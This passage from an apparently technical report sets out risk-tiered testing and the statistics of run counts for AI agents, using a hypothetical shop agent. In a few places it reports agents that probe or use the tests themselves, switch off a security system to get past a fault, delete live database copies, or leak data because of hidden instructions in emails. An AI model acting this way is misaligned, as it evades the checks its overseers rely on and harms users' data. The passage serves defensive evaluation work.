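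A second defence marked off untrusted text so that the model could recognize it. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three out of 50. The two extra runs could easily be chance, but the example shows why a regression suite should record the severity of each failure as well as the failure rate.

The scale needs changes before developers can use it for ordinary mistakes. It gives reach more weight than reversibility, so sending an unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider (level 4) ranks above permanently deleting all the user's own files (level 3). It also does not account for amounts of money. The grading program counts a change as harmful only if it serves the attacker's goal, so a refund accidentally sent to the wrong customer would score 0. For regression tests, developers would have to compare each action with the correct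 one.

### Harmless steps that add up

Reading usually gets the lowest rank because it changes nothing. It is class A1 in the Profile, Owiredu-Ashley fixes all 14 read-only tools at level 0, and Kang and colleagues write no rules for such tools. But reading can lead to a leak if an agent looks up one customer's address and then includes it in a reply to another. A lookup can also leak data by itself. If hidden text in an email causes an agent to open a web address that contains a customer's details, the website's owner receives those details in the request.

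Hsu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their ranking of reads ignores leaks and thefts through security weaknesses, which are outside the Profile's scope. They also say that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. A workable rule is to rank a read by how sensitive the data is and where the agent could send it. Reading private records should rank at least as high as sending an outside message if the agent can also write to customers or open web pages.

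Other combinations involve several agents. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can make a payment that none of them could make alone. The researchers therefore want banks to record and test the combined action as well as each separate action.

The order of actions can matter too. The shop can recover a refund sent to the wrong person if the recipient agrees to return it. But if the agent then deletes that person's account, the shop may lose the contact details it needs to ask for the money back. Owiredu-Ashley's level 6 covers a similar sequence, where an agent sends information to an attacker and then deletes the sent message. That level applies only when severity increases from one action to the next. Ten wrongful refunds of $500 would stay at level 4, the same as one, though they would cost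 the shop $5,000.

Developers can rank a dangerous sequence as if it were a single action, but they can't do this by hand for every combination. An agent with four actions has only six pairs, while one with 30 has 435. Developers can reasonably start with pairs in which one action obtains private data or moves money and the other sends the data out or destroys the record. For repeated refunds, limiting the total amount an agent can refund in a day is simpler than ranking each refund higher.

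### Who should assign the rank?

There is reason for caution about having the agent's own model rank its actions, even though it can assess each one in context with little extra effort. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three tests of models, based on 328 records in which agents had done something risky in a simulated environment, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. Models recognized the risk more than 98% of the time when the situation was described in general terms, but an average of 78% of the time when they saw the full record. When they had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in only 13% of cases on average, and the best model did so in 26%.

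The design of the tests affects these figures. Every record was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The researchers also chose situations in which agents had already acted badly, which made poor results on the third test more likely. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Leading models in AURA-Eval acted unsafely less often, which suggests progress, but the tests differ too much to compare directly.

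Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model check each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. This raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9% to 72%, whereas safety instructions alone raised it to 54%. Models may therefore be more useful for criticizing a proposed action than for restraining themselves during a task.

Models can also apply a written scale quite consistently. Owiredu-Ashley gave three models from different companies plain descriptions of 188 runs, and their grades exactly matched his program's in 86% to 97% of cases. However, all three rated every level 6 run as level 4, though there were only three such runs. Models can therefore agree with each other because they make the same mistake.

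There is less evidence about how well people make these judgments. POLAR relies on a human curator, who must approve any rules a model drafts before they take effect, but Kang and colleagues didn't measure how much work this takes or how many errors curators make. Hsu and colleagues warn that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They propose that institutions classify the same examples independently, and they list the consistency of reviewers as an open research question.

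Until someone answers that question, the most defensible approach is to have people judge what they know best. The engineers who run a database know whether they can restore it, and the employees who handle complaints know how a wrongful deletion affects a customer. A second person from outside the agent's team can rank the actions independently. If the two rankings differ, the higher rank should apply until someone establishes the facts. A model can suggest dangers that both people missed, and its warning can raise a rank. It shouldn't be able to lower one, because the same misjudgement by the model could then make an action more likely to go wrong and reduce the testing meant to catch it.

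### Ranking the shop's four actions

The table ranks the shop's actions in four tiers. The severity levels apply when the agent gets the action wrong and the shop is the agent's user.

| Action | Profile class | Can the shop undo it? | Severity level | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | A3 | Yes, by discarding it | 2 | Low |
| Grant store credit | A8 | For a day, unless the customer spends it | 4 | Medium |
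| Send a bank refund | A9 | No, but the recipient may repay it | 4 | High |
| Delete an account | A6 or A11 | No | 4 | Critical |

The severity scale can't separate the last three actions, because each affects a customer. The Profile's classes rank refunds above store credit but don't clearly place deletion. The order therefore depends on the size of the loss and the chance of recovering it. A mistaken credit costs at most $20. A mistaken refund can cost $500, and the shop depends on the recipient to return it. A wrongful deletion destroys a customer's order history and any remaining credit, and the shop can't fully rebuild the account. Deletion stays in the top tier even if the agent does it only a few times a month.

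This order depends on how the shop operates. If the shop kept deleted accounts for 30 days and had rehearsed restoring them, deletion could move down to the medium tier, below refunds. If refunds had no upper limit, they would belong in the critical tier. If employees approved drafts without reading them, drafts would belong at least in the medium tier.

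## What should be tested at each risk tier?

A risk tier records how serious a mistake would be, but developers still have to decide which tests each tier gets. El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and sets acceptable limits, from evaluation, which measures how often failures occur and enforces those limits through release and rollback decisions. A test plan connects the two. For the hypothetical shop agent, it has to turn "deletion is critical" into specific scenarios, graders and release conditions.

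Higher-risk tiers need tests of failure conditions as well as more runs. Repeating an easy refund 500 times doesn't show what the agent does when the payment system fails halfway through one.

### Ways to test an action in more depth

Higher-risk tiers should be tested on a wider range of scenarios. Hsu and colleagues list routine and difficult tasks, requests at or beyond the edge of the agent's job, attempts to provoke forbidden actions, conflicting instructions, outdated data, broken tools and slow handovers to people. Common questions may be enough to test an agent that drafts replies. One that issues refunds should also be tested on requests for $499 and $501, two customers with the same name, and a customer who asks twice for the same refund. Anthropic recommends testing cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. If every deletion scenario contained an improper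 request, an agent that refused all deletions would get a perfect score.

The test environment has to reproduce whatever makes the action difficult or dangerous. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 12 tasks in running computer systems, such as recovering a database server that has stopped responding. It uses a container (a lightweight isolated environment) for one task and groups of virtual or physical machines for the rest. A container can't test control of a machine's physical power supply, and a single program can't reproduce a fault that depends on the state of other machines. Similarly, the shop can test drafts against a few saved orders, but to test refunds it needs a payment test system with realistic delays, duplicate checks and error messages. Hsu and colleagues want each result to state how the test setting differed from the real one.

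At higher tiers, developers should also introduce faults deliberately. For example, the payment tool might send the money but time out before confirming it, and an agent that simply tries again would pay the customer twice. Some tests should combine faults, because assessing risks separately can underestimate the losses when they occur together. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of which included an attack that simultaneously made harmful actions more likely, made the damage harder to repair and widened the agent's reach. Attacks occurred in 98% of the costliest 1% of sessions. The average financial loss was 2.1 times the figure they got by averaging the three factors separately and multiplying the averages.

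Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so the size of the effect is little evidence about any real agent. But the mechanism is plausible, and a suite that tests hidden instructions and a broken alarm only in separate scenarios would miss it. Some high-tier scenarios should include both.

Grading can also become stricter as risk rises. Anthropic describes weighted scoring, where the combined score has to reach a threshold, and binary scoring, where every grader must pass. Weighted scoring suits drafts, because an accurate answer can make up for a slightly brusque tone. Refunds need binary scoring, because paying the wrong person should fail the test however polite the message is.

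Human review is hardest to scale. Model judges can take over much of the reading, but El Filali and Bedar warn that these judges introduce their own biases. People can therefore read a small sample of low-tier transcripts to check the model judge, and spend most of their time on critical scenarios, including those the agent passed.

### Who should run the tests?

Hsu and colleagues propose a record for banks' agents called the Agent Reliability Profile. Its three levels of assurance describe how good the evidence is, not how well the agent performs.

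| Level | What happens | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings, without running the agent | This is what it believes it has deployed |
| 2. Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions it tested |
| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in the bank's environment | The same, on an outsider's evidence |

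Even Level 1 can reveal that an agent's login lets it change records that the bank's policy allows it only to read. At Level 2, the bank tests what the agent can actually change. Level 3 uses the same testing software and requirements, except that the assessor runs the software and signs the result instead of the bank. That reduces the conflict of interest, but if the assessor reuses the bank's scenarios, any gaps in them remain. For the critical tier, an outside tester should write some of the scenarios as well as run them.

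The claim in a Profile has four parts: how much the agent does without a person, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Each part gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. Suppose an independent assessor has tested the shop agent's actions and setting (Level 3), the shop has tested its autonomy (Level 2), and nobody has tested whether the $500 refund cap is switched on (Level 1). The headline is Level 1. An average would give 2.25 and hide the untested cap. An agent at Level 1 on all four parts would get the same headline, so the Profile also shows the four levels separately.

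The bank sets floors, or minimum performance requirements, and checks them before it calculates any graded result. In the draft's example of a coding agent, one floor requires the agent to attempt no catastrophic action during the tests. For an agent that reviews possible financial crime, the floors rule out invented facts in a written case summary and any attempt to contact a customer. Both examples also require the agent's ability to recognize tasks outside its tested domain to be "above the mandatory threshold", but neither gives a number. A floor of zero attempts also means little until someone decides how many test runs it covers.

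Hsu and colleagues suggest Levels 1 and 2 mainly for lower-risk agents and Level 3 for higher-risk ones, but they leave the choice to the institution or its regulator. They also say that if many agents run on one platform, an independent assessor can test the platform's controls once, and each agent's Profile can refer to that result instead of repeating the tests. The shop could do the same with a refund cap that several agents share. However, a fault in a shared control undermines every Profile that relies on it.

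The Profile is still a working draft and reports no trial results. In the second of five planned phases, institutions would fill in Profiles for real agents, and in the third they would run the tests. The third phase would count as a success if the tests surprised the institutions, for example by finding controls that were documented but never configured. Whether such findings justify the cost would be decided afterward.

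### Why a successful task is not enough

Suppose a customer asks the shop to stop sending marketing emails. The agent tries to delete the customer's account, the permission system blocks the deletion, and the agent then finds the right setting and turns the emails off. The task succeeded and the database is correct. But if the old version never attempted the deletion in 200 runs and the new version attempted it 12 times, the agent has become more dangerous, and only the permission system prevented it from deleting accounts.

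High-tier tests need to record what the agent tried to do, what the controls blocked, and the system's final state. Hsu and colleagues include attempted and blocked forbidden actions among their standard measures. Developers should report the two counts separately, because a rise in attempts is a regression even if the controls block every one. If they do, the interception rate is 100% whether the agent made two attempts or 200.

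Results from Gao and colleagues show that a test that stops once the service responds can pass unfinished work. They gave 18 combinations of agent software and model three attempts at each task, then sorted the scored checks by what they tested. Agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, for example after a restart, and 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. One required agents to close the incident record, which they did in only one of 54 checks. The three categories also cover different mixes of tasks, so the percentages don't show how many successful repairs later failed.

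The shop's equivalent of a durability check is to look at a refund again after the payment system has finished processing it, because the money comes back if the agent sent it to a closed card. The morning after a deletion, the test should also confirm that the account hasn't been restored from another database.

An agent can also take reckless actions that don't show in the final state. Gao and colleagues had a model review the commands that agents issued, and kept 27 flagged commands out of 16,511. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live database copies. Two switched off a security system across a group of seven machines to get around one faulty profile. The other 22 were attempts to inspect or use the tests themselves, so developers should keep graders and answers where the agent can't reach them. The 27 flags aren't enough to estimate how often agents behave this way, because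 the logs were incomplete and the researchers lacked a full record of what the reviewing model had cleared.

An agent can do damage just by investigating a problem. In a database recovery task, some agents opened the database before copying a log of recent changes. Opening the database could cause its software to discard the records they needed. This kind of error affected 13 of the 18 combinations at least once. A test of a "read-only" step should therefore compare the data before and after the step.

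### When is detection too late?

Finding the mistake afterwards doesn't help with some irreversible harms. If an agent erases a customer's order history and the shop has no backup, an alert won't restore it. Nagaraj and Lee formalise this observation in a theorem about when an organisation has to make an action impossible.

In one example, an agent can make irreversible external transfers of at least $50,000 each. The organisation limits the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to $2,500. Under the least favourable conditions considered, such a transfer goes wrong in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions could make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there would be at least 59% of $50,000, or nearly $30,000. Better detection and recovery can reduce the agent's other losses to almost nothing, but the transfers alone would still put the average at about twelve times the limit.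 The only remaining option is to stop the agent from making them. The cheapest solution found requires the organisation to make about 99% of this class of action impossible.

The choice of limit matters because a test report that gives only a percentile can hide the most serious failures. In a related simulation, with more review and better recovery, the loss at the 99th percentile (the loss that only 1% of sessions exceed) fell below $2,500. The average loss across that worst 1% never did, because the remaining catastrophes were rare but very expensive.

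The theorem assumes that review cannot stop the transfer. That is true by definition when review happens afterwards, but not when an employee approves each payment before it leaves. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review stops some share of the bad transfers in time, the minimum loss shrinks by that share, and review can partly replace prevention. They conclude that each organisation has to defend the assumption for its own system.

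By their figures, a reviewer would have to stop more than 98% of these transfers to meet the limit, even with no other losses. Without prevention, the transfers alone caused an average simulated loss of about $148,000 in the worst 1% of sessions. A reviewer who stopped 90% of them at random would leave about $15,000, still six times the limit. In another of their simulations, reviewers could block irreversible actions and had a 90% chance of stopping each harmful action they examined, but they couldn't examine everything. About 660 catastrophes still got through per million sessions.

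The important distinction is whether a control acts before or after the harm. An approval step and a withheld permission both act before it, but they differ in how often they fail, and human approval tends to weaken with routine. Keeping deleted accounts for 30 days would also make later detection useful again.

Prevention works best for actions the agent never needs to take. Nagaraj and Lee suggest withholding permission for these actions or sending them through a separate, non-agent process with its own authorisation. For example, the shop agent could file a deletion request that an ordinary program carries out only after the customer confirms it by email. Wrong refunds are harder to prevent because sending refunds is part of the agent's job. A cap can block a $5,000 refund, but developers can't write a simple rule to check whether a $200 refund is going to the right customer, so they still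 have to test the agent's judgement.

### Testing the block itself

When safety depends on a block, the block needs the strictest tests. Some of these tests are easier than testing the agent because a developer can leave out the model and send forbidden requests straight to the tool, such as a deletion without a confirmation code or a refund of $500.01. An ordinary program should refuse these requests every time, so even one success indicates a fault rather than random variation. Running thousands of these tests after each change takes little compute.

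It is harder to find every route to the same result. An agent that can't call the deletion tool might still be able to overwrite each field of an account with blanks. It might split a $5,000 refund into ten payments of $500. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, an agent that had lost its email tool reached the attacker through a calendar invitation. Developers should start from the harmful result and search for every combination of permissions that could produce it. If the block has to cover 99% of a class of action, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example, a single forgotten tool could leave coverage far below that.

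The tool should also refuse the deletion if the service that checks permissions stops responding, and developers should test this by switching that service off. They also need to test that valid requests still get through, because if the block often stops valid requests, employees may start looking for ways around it.

### A test plan for the shop's agent

The following example plan applies these choices to the shop's four actions. A real shop would adjust it to its own systems.

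| | Draft a reply (low) | Grant store credit (medium) | Send a bank refund (high) | Delete an account (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios** | Common questions and recent complaints | Valid and invalid claims, amounts near $20, repeat requests | Duplicate orders, customers with the same name, amounts near $500 | Clear requests, vague ones such as "remove my details", accounts awaiting a refund |
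| **Environment** | Saved orders and policies | Copy of the credit system | Realistic payment test system | Full copy of the customer systems, which developers reset before each run |
| **Final state** | Facts match the order and the policy | Right customer and amount, and the shop can still withdraw the credit | One payment of the right amount to the right account, with a second check after processing | Only the requested account is gone, with a second check the next day |
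| **Attempts to record** | Any action other than looking up or drafting | Credit above $20 | Refunds above the cap or to a new account | Any deletion without a confirmed request |
| **Faults and attacks** | Missing order details | Timeout after the credit goes through | Timeout after payment, hidden instructions in a message | Hidden instructions combined with a permission failure, direct attacks on the block |
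| **Human review** | Small sample | All failures | All failures and a sample of passes | Every transcript |
| **Tester** | Agent's developers | Agent's developers | Another team | Outside tester, who also writes some scenarios |
| **Floor** | No other customer's details | No credit above $20 | No duplicate or misdirected payment | No unconfirmed attempt, and no other route to deletion |

Drafts are in the lowest tier but still have a floor, because an employee in a hurry might send a draft that gives one customer's address to another. The refund floor covers only completed payments, because an agent that proposes a $600 refund and accepts the tool's refusal may only have misread the cap. Developers should count that attempt without automatically stopping the release. The deletion floor also covers attempts, because trying to delete an account that nobody asked to delete is much harder to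 excuse.

The tests in the last column are a lot of work for something the agent does a few times a month, which may be a good reason not to automate it. If an employee can handle all the deletions in half an hour a month, the shop can withdraw the agent's permission to delete, test that the permission is gone, and skip most of the tests in that column.

### Do light tests neglect small errors?

Critics can object that tiering neglects the work an agent does most. Suppose the shop's agent drafts 20,000 replies a month and each faulty draft costs $2 in employee time. If a new version raises the error rate from 2% to 6%, the shop loses another $1,600 a month. Suppose the same version also raises the rate of wrongful deletions from 1% to 5%. With ten deletions a month and a loss of $300 per mistake, that adds only $120 a month on average. A light suite of 20 draft runs would have about a two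 in three chance of showing at most one failure, so it would probably miss the costlier regression.

The errors may not be independent either. A new model that misreads the returns policy can repeat the mistake in thousands of drafts before anyone sees the pattern. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a similar effect across 256 agents. The reserve needed to cover recoverable losses in 99% of cases was $153 per agent when the agents failed independently, and $782 when they shared a model and tended to fail together.

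The objection is correct about the number of tests, but it doesn't justify giving drafts and deletions the same kinds of tests. The harm from one mistake should determine whether an action needs attack scenarios, an outside tester or a block. Exposure should help determine how many runs it gets. Drafts may need hundreds of runs, but most take little work because they need only a saved order and an automatic grader. The shop can also track how heavily employees edit the drafts. Exposure should only add tests, because cutting them for rare actions would leave deletion with hardly any.

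It is unclear how much better a tiered suite performs in practice. Hsu and colleagues recommend more assurance for riskier agents but don't compare the results with those of a uniform suite. Gao and colleagues gave every task three attempts regardless of risk, so their results can't settle the question. A fair experiment would plant known faults in several agents, give a tiered and a uniform suite the same budget, and add up the harm from the faults each suite missed. It should include some actions in the wrong tier, because one advantage of a uniform suite is that it doesn't depend on anyone ranking the actions correctly.

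## How many runs does each risk tier need?

The shop's test plan has floors, such as no unconfirmed deletion attempts, but a clean result means little unless the plan also specifies the number of runs. An agent that wrongly deletes an account in one run out of 50 would have about a two-in-three chance of completing 20 runs without a mistake.

The number of runs depends on what the developers want to claim. They can show that the new version fails rarely enough by testing it alone, but to show that it fails no more often than the old one, they have to compare the two. If the shop can accept errors in 2.5% of drafts, a new version that gets 2% wrong is good enough, but it is still a regression if the old version got 0.5% wrong.

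### Is the failure rate low enough?

Suppose the agent fails each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Developers want n to be large enough that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate would rarely manage this. If they accept a 5% chance of passing such an agent, they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

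n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good approximation. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. This doesn't mean that an agent with 299 clean runs has a 95% chance of being safe.

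The shop can derive the acceptable failure rate from the loss it can tolerate. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of $500 a month from each kind of action. The figures below are for a busier shop than before, with business customers for whom a wrongful deletion is very expensive.

| Action | Times a month | Cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
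| Draft a reply | 20,000 | $1 | 2.5% | 119 |
| Grant store credit | 5,000 | $20 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Send a bank refund | 1,000 | $200 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| Delete an account | 100 | $5,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

At $5,000 each, 100 mistaken deletions would cost $500,000, so the shop can accept one mistake in 1,000 deletions. Deletions need 25 times as many runs as drafts, even though the agent writes 200 drafts for every deletion.

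Making an action reversible can save more runs than any statistical method. If the shop keeps deleted accounts for 30 days and reliably notices mistakes within that time, a wrong deletion might cost $250 instead of $5,000. The acceptable failure rate then rises to 2%, and the number of required runs falls from 2,995 to 149.

The calculation is weak for dangerous actions that are rare, because it lets them fail at a higher rate. With ten deletions a month instead of 100, the acceptable failure rate would be 1% and the shop would need only 299 runs, half as many as for store credit. The expected loss would still be $500 a month, but it would come as one $5,000 loss about every ten months. A shop that finds a loss that large unacceptable should limit the failure rate of its most dangerous actions directly, no matter how rarely the agent takes them.

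Requiring zero failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. Developers can allow a failure or two if they run more tests.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a 1% limit | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
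| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan for 299 runs but extend the test to 473 whenever they see one failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they fix the fault that caused the failure, they have a new version of the agent and have to restart the count.

### Has the new version got worse?

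Comparing two versions takes more runs because chance affects both results. The variance of a pass rate over n runs is p(1 − p)/n, where p is now the true pass rate. The variance of the difference between two versions' pass rates is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

Suppose developers want a false alarm in only 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. They then have to ignore any drop smaller than 1.645 standard errors. If they also want a 90% chance of catching a real drop, it has to be another 1.282 standard errors above that cutoff, or 2.926 in total. Squaring 2.926 gives 8.564, and rearranging gives the number of runs for each version:

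n = 8.564 × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_old − p_new)²

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a proposed framework for regression testing agents, uses this standard formula. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the bracketed terms add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so each version needs 215 runs.

| Fall in pass rate | Runs for each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 215 |
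| 98% to 94% | 407 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,527 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | About 25,600 |

The second row is the regression in drafts from the earlier example, which a suite of 20 runs would probably have missed. The last row shows why comparing versions is a poor main test for critical actions. Detecting a doubling of wrongful deletions from 0.1% to 0.2% would take more than 50,000 runs across both versions, whereas showing that the new version stays below 0.1% can take 2,995. Comparisons work best where failures are fairly common, as with drafts, or where developers count something more frequent than completed harm, such as blocked attempts.

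Running both versions on the same scenarios makes the comparison more sensitive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired pass/fail results. The test uses only the scenarios where the two versions' results differ. Suppose each version attempts 200 scenarios once. Both pass 170, both fail 12, only the old version passes 15, and only the new version passes 3. If the change had made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that passed in each of the 18 scenarios where they differ, and the new version would pass three or fewer of them only 0.4% of the time. Comparing only the totals, 185 and 173, gives weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a drop that large about 2.5% of the time.

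The same idea can save human graders work. When two versions give the same answer, neither can be more accurate on that case, so people only need to grade the disagreements. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), realistic updates leave 80% to 99.9% of answers unchanged. If two versions disagree on no more than 1% of requests, accuracy can't have changed by more than one percentage point. Comparing answers is easiest when they are labels, such as the department that should handle a complaint. An agent's transcripts almost never match exactly, so its developers would have to compare final database states, and even those may differ between two runs of the same version.

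### Pass, fail and inconclusive

If a new version passes 16 of 20 runs and the old one passed 18, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the true pass rate could also have fallen by as much as 28 percentage points. With too few runs, almost any regression can go undetected, so a gate that releases every version without a detected problem gives developers a reason to test less.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports a simulation with 32 groups of cases in which a gate that blocked updates only on evidence of harm released a harmful update in 99.7% of trials. A gate that required evidence that no group had got worse by more than a set tolerance released it in 2.6%. The 99.7% comes from one unfavourable combination of settings, so it isn't a typical rate for real releases, but any small test can miss harm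 in the same way.

Allowing three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) avoids the problem. Bhardwaj calculates a confidence interval, a range of pass rates that fit the results, and compares it with a threshold. The agent passes if the whole range is above the threshold and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. With 50 runs, the range is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 100 runs, the range starts at 83%, so the verdict is still inconclusive. With 200 runs, it starts just above 85%, so the agent passes.

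Bhardwaj's rule for comparing versions fails the new version only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop the developers care about. If that minimum is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop will fall below 10 by chance about half the time. The rule will then miss the regression, even with the 215 runs that should give a 90% chance of catching it. Developers can avoid this by setting the minimum well below the drop they need to catch. In this example, a minimum of 5 points brings the chance back to about 90%.

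An inconclusive result needs a different response at each tier. Bhardwaj's release gate sends every inconclusive result to a person. When the agent writes drafts, that person could reasonably release the new version and watch how heavily employees edit its drafts. When the agent deletes data, the default should be to keep the old version, or withhold permission to delete, until more runs give a conclusive result.

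### Can developers stop early?

Developers would like to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. But if they recalculate after every few runs and stop when the agent passes, a bad agent gets many chances to pass on a lucky streak.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulates model updates that are supposed to change behaviour only within a declared area, with a tolerance of 2% for changes elsewhere. A standard test should wrongly approve 5% of updates at the edge of that tolerance. When the test was repeated after every five samples, it wrongly approved 33%.

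Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a valid way to stop early. It keeps a running score of how well the results fit two competing pass rates. To choose between 90% and 80%, with the usual error rates, each passing run lowers the score by 0.118 and each failing run raises it by 0.693. The agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. An agent therefore needs at least 20 runs to pass, but can fail after five.

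If the true rate is either 90% or 80%, this test takes about 54 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 102 to answer the same question. Both figures are lower than 215 because these tests compare one version with a fixed standard, not with another version that also needs runs. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that savings depend on how clear the answer is. An agent with a pass rate near 85%, halfway between the two rates, would need about 80 runs on average.

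Another method treats the test as a series of bets. Developers start with an imaginary $1 and bet on each run that the agent's failure rate is below the limit, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly at the limit. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore strong evidence that the failure rate is below the limit, so developers can check the balance after every run.

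Suppose the limit is 1% and the developers stake half their balance each time. A clean run increases the balance by about 0.5%, and a failure halves it. They reach $20 after 595 clean runs, and need about 138 more for each failure. If they stake everything each time, they reach $20 after 299 clean runs, the same number the zero-failure formula gives. But one failure leaves them with nothing.

Testing that lets developers check results at any time takes more runs. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, a perfectly contained update needs 451 samples under a method that allows constant checking and works for every tolerance at once, while a fixed zero-failure test for a single 2% tolerance needs 149. The fixed test may be better for developers who know exactly what they want to prove and don't mind waiting for the result.

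Betting is more attractive when people have to grade the results, because grading a run may cost more than the run itself. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, reduced it or left it within a tolerance. A model first estimates the result for every case, and the method then picks cases for people to grade.

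The shop has reason to have employees read some refund transcripts that the model judge was certain about, as well as those it was unsure about. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is correct, and it is wrong, a single human grade can overturn a lot of evidence. The method has to allow for that, so it can make only small bets if it rarely picks such cases. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the standard way of picking cases needed more human grades as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. They got the lowest totals by also checking confident verdicts, more often where the judge could be further off in the harmful direction.

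Developers using Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate and update these probabilities after each run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the conclusion is valid whatever rule ended the test, because it depends only on the starting assumptions and the data. If all failure rates are equally likely at the start, 298 clean runs give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, almost the same number of runs as before.

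A more optimistic starting assumption would reduce the number of runs needed, though, and a team that wants to release its agent has a motive to choose one. The method also doesn't guarantee that a bad agent will pass at most 5% of the time. For high-tier actions, a fixed limit on that error is easier to defend to an outsider.

Any early stopping rule makes testing less predictable. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that two rounds may end after different numbers of runs, which makes results harder to reproduce. It adds that someone still has to decide in advance how large a difference matters.

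### Why repeating one scenario isn't enough

All these calculations assume that each run is an independent sample of the agent's work, which isn't true of a hundred runs of one deletion scenario. Those runs can show how reliably the agent deletes that customer's account, but not what it does when a customer has two accounts and wants to close one.

Some current agents get nearly the same result each time they repeat a task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The agent fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so the last 200 runs added very little information to the first 50.

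Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies to agents. It is the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if all scenarios are equally hard and 1 if each scenario either always passes or always fails. For S scenarios with R runs each and a correlation of c, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average is roughly:

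S × R / [1 + (R − 1) × c]

In the GPT-6 Astra results, runs of the same scenario have a correlation of about 0.93, so the 250 runs are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. For the shop's deletions, running 30 scenarios 100 times each would give the required total of about 3,000 runs. But with a correlation of 0.5, those runs would be equivalent to only 59 independent ones, and no number of repeats could raise that above 60. That is far too few to support a claim about a failure rate of one in 1,000 deletions.

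Developers who treat every run as separate evidence get a false sense of precision. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates the uncertainty from 20 tasks both this way and with runs grouped by task. Treating runs separately makes the uncertainty keep shrinking as runs accumulate, but much of it remains when runs are grouped, because there are still only 20 tasks.

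*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends starting with two or three runs of each problem, measuring how much the results vary within and between problems, and spending most of the remaining budget on new problems. This advice is based on 99 Python programming problems, and the study does not establish whether it holds when models generate text with more randomness.

Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for how many scenarios are enough, so teams rely on edge cases, expert judgement and groups of similar user requests. The shop could have a program vary names, amounts, order histories and wording to produce thousands of deletion scenarios. But if they all come from one person's template, they all miss whatever that template leaves out, and the shop has fewer independent tests than scenarios.

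Repetition is more useful when developers want to know only whether the new version is worse on the existing suite, because differences between scenarios affect both versions equally and cancel out. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent on 128 tasks in two sessions of 512 runs each. The agent failed 83 tasks on all eight attempts and solved 10 on all eight, so only the other 35 could add random variation to the overall score. The score's standard deviation between sessions was about 1 percentage point, while a calculation that assumes independent runs would predict 1.75 points. The formula for two versions would therefore call for about three times as many runs as a comparison on those same tasks needs.

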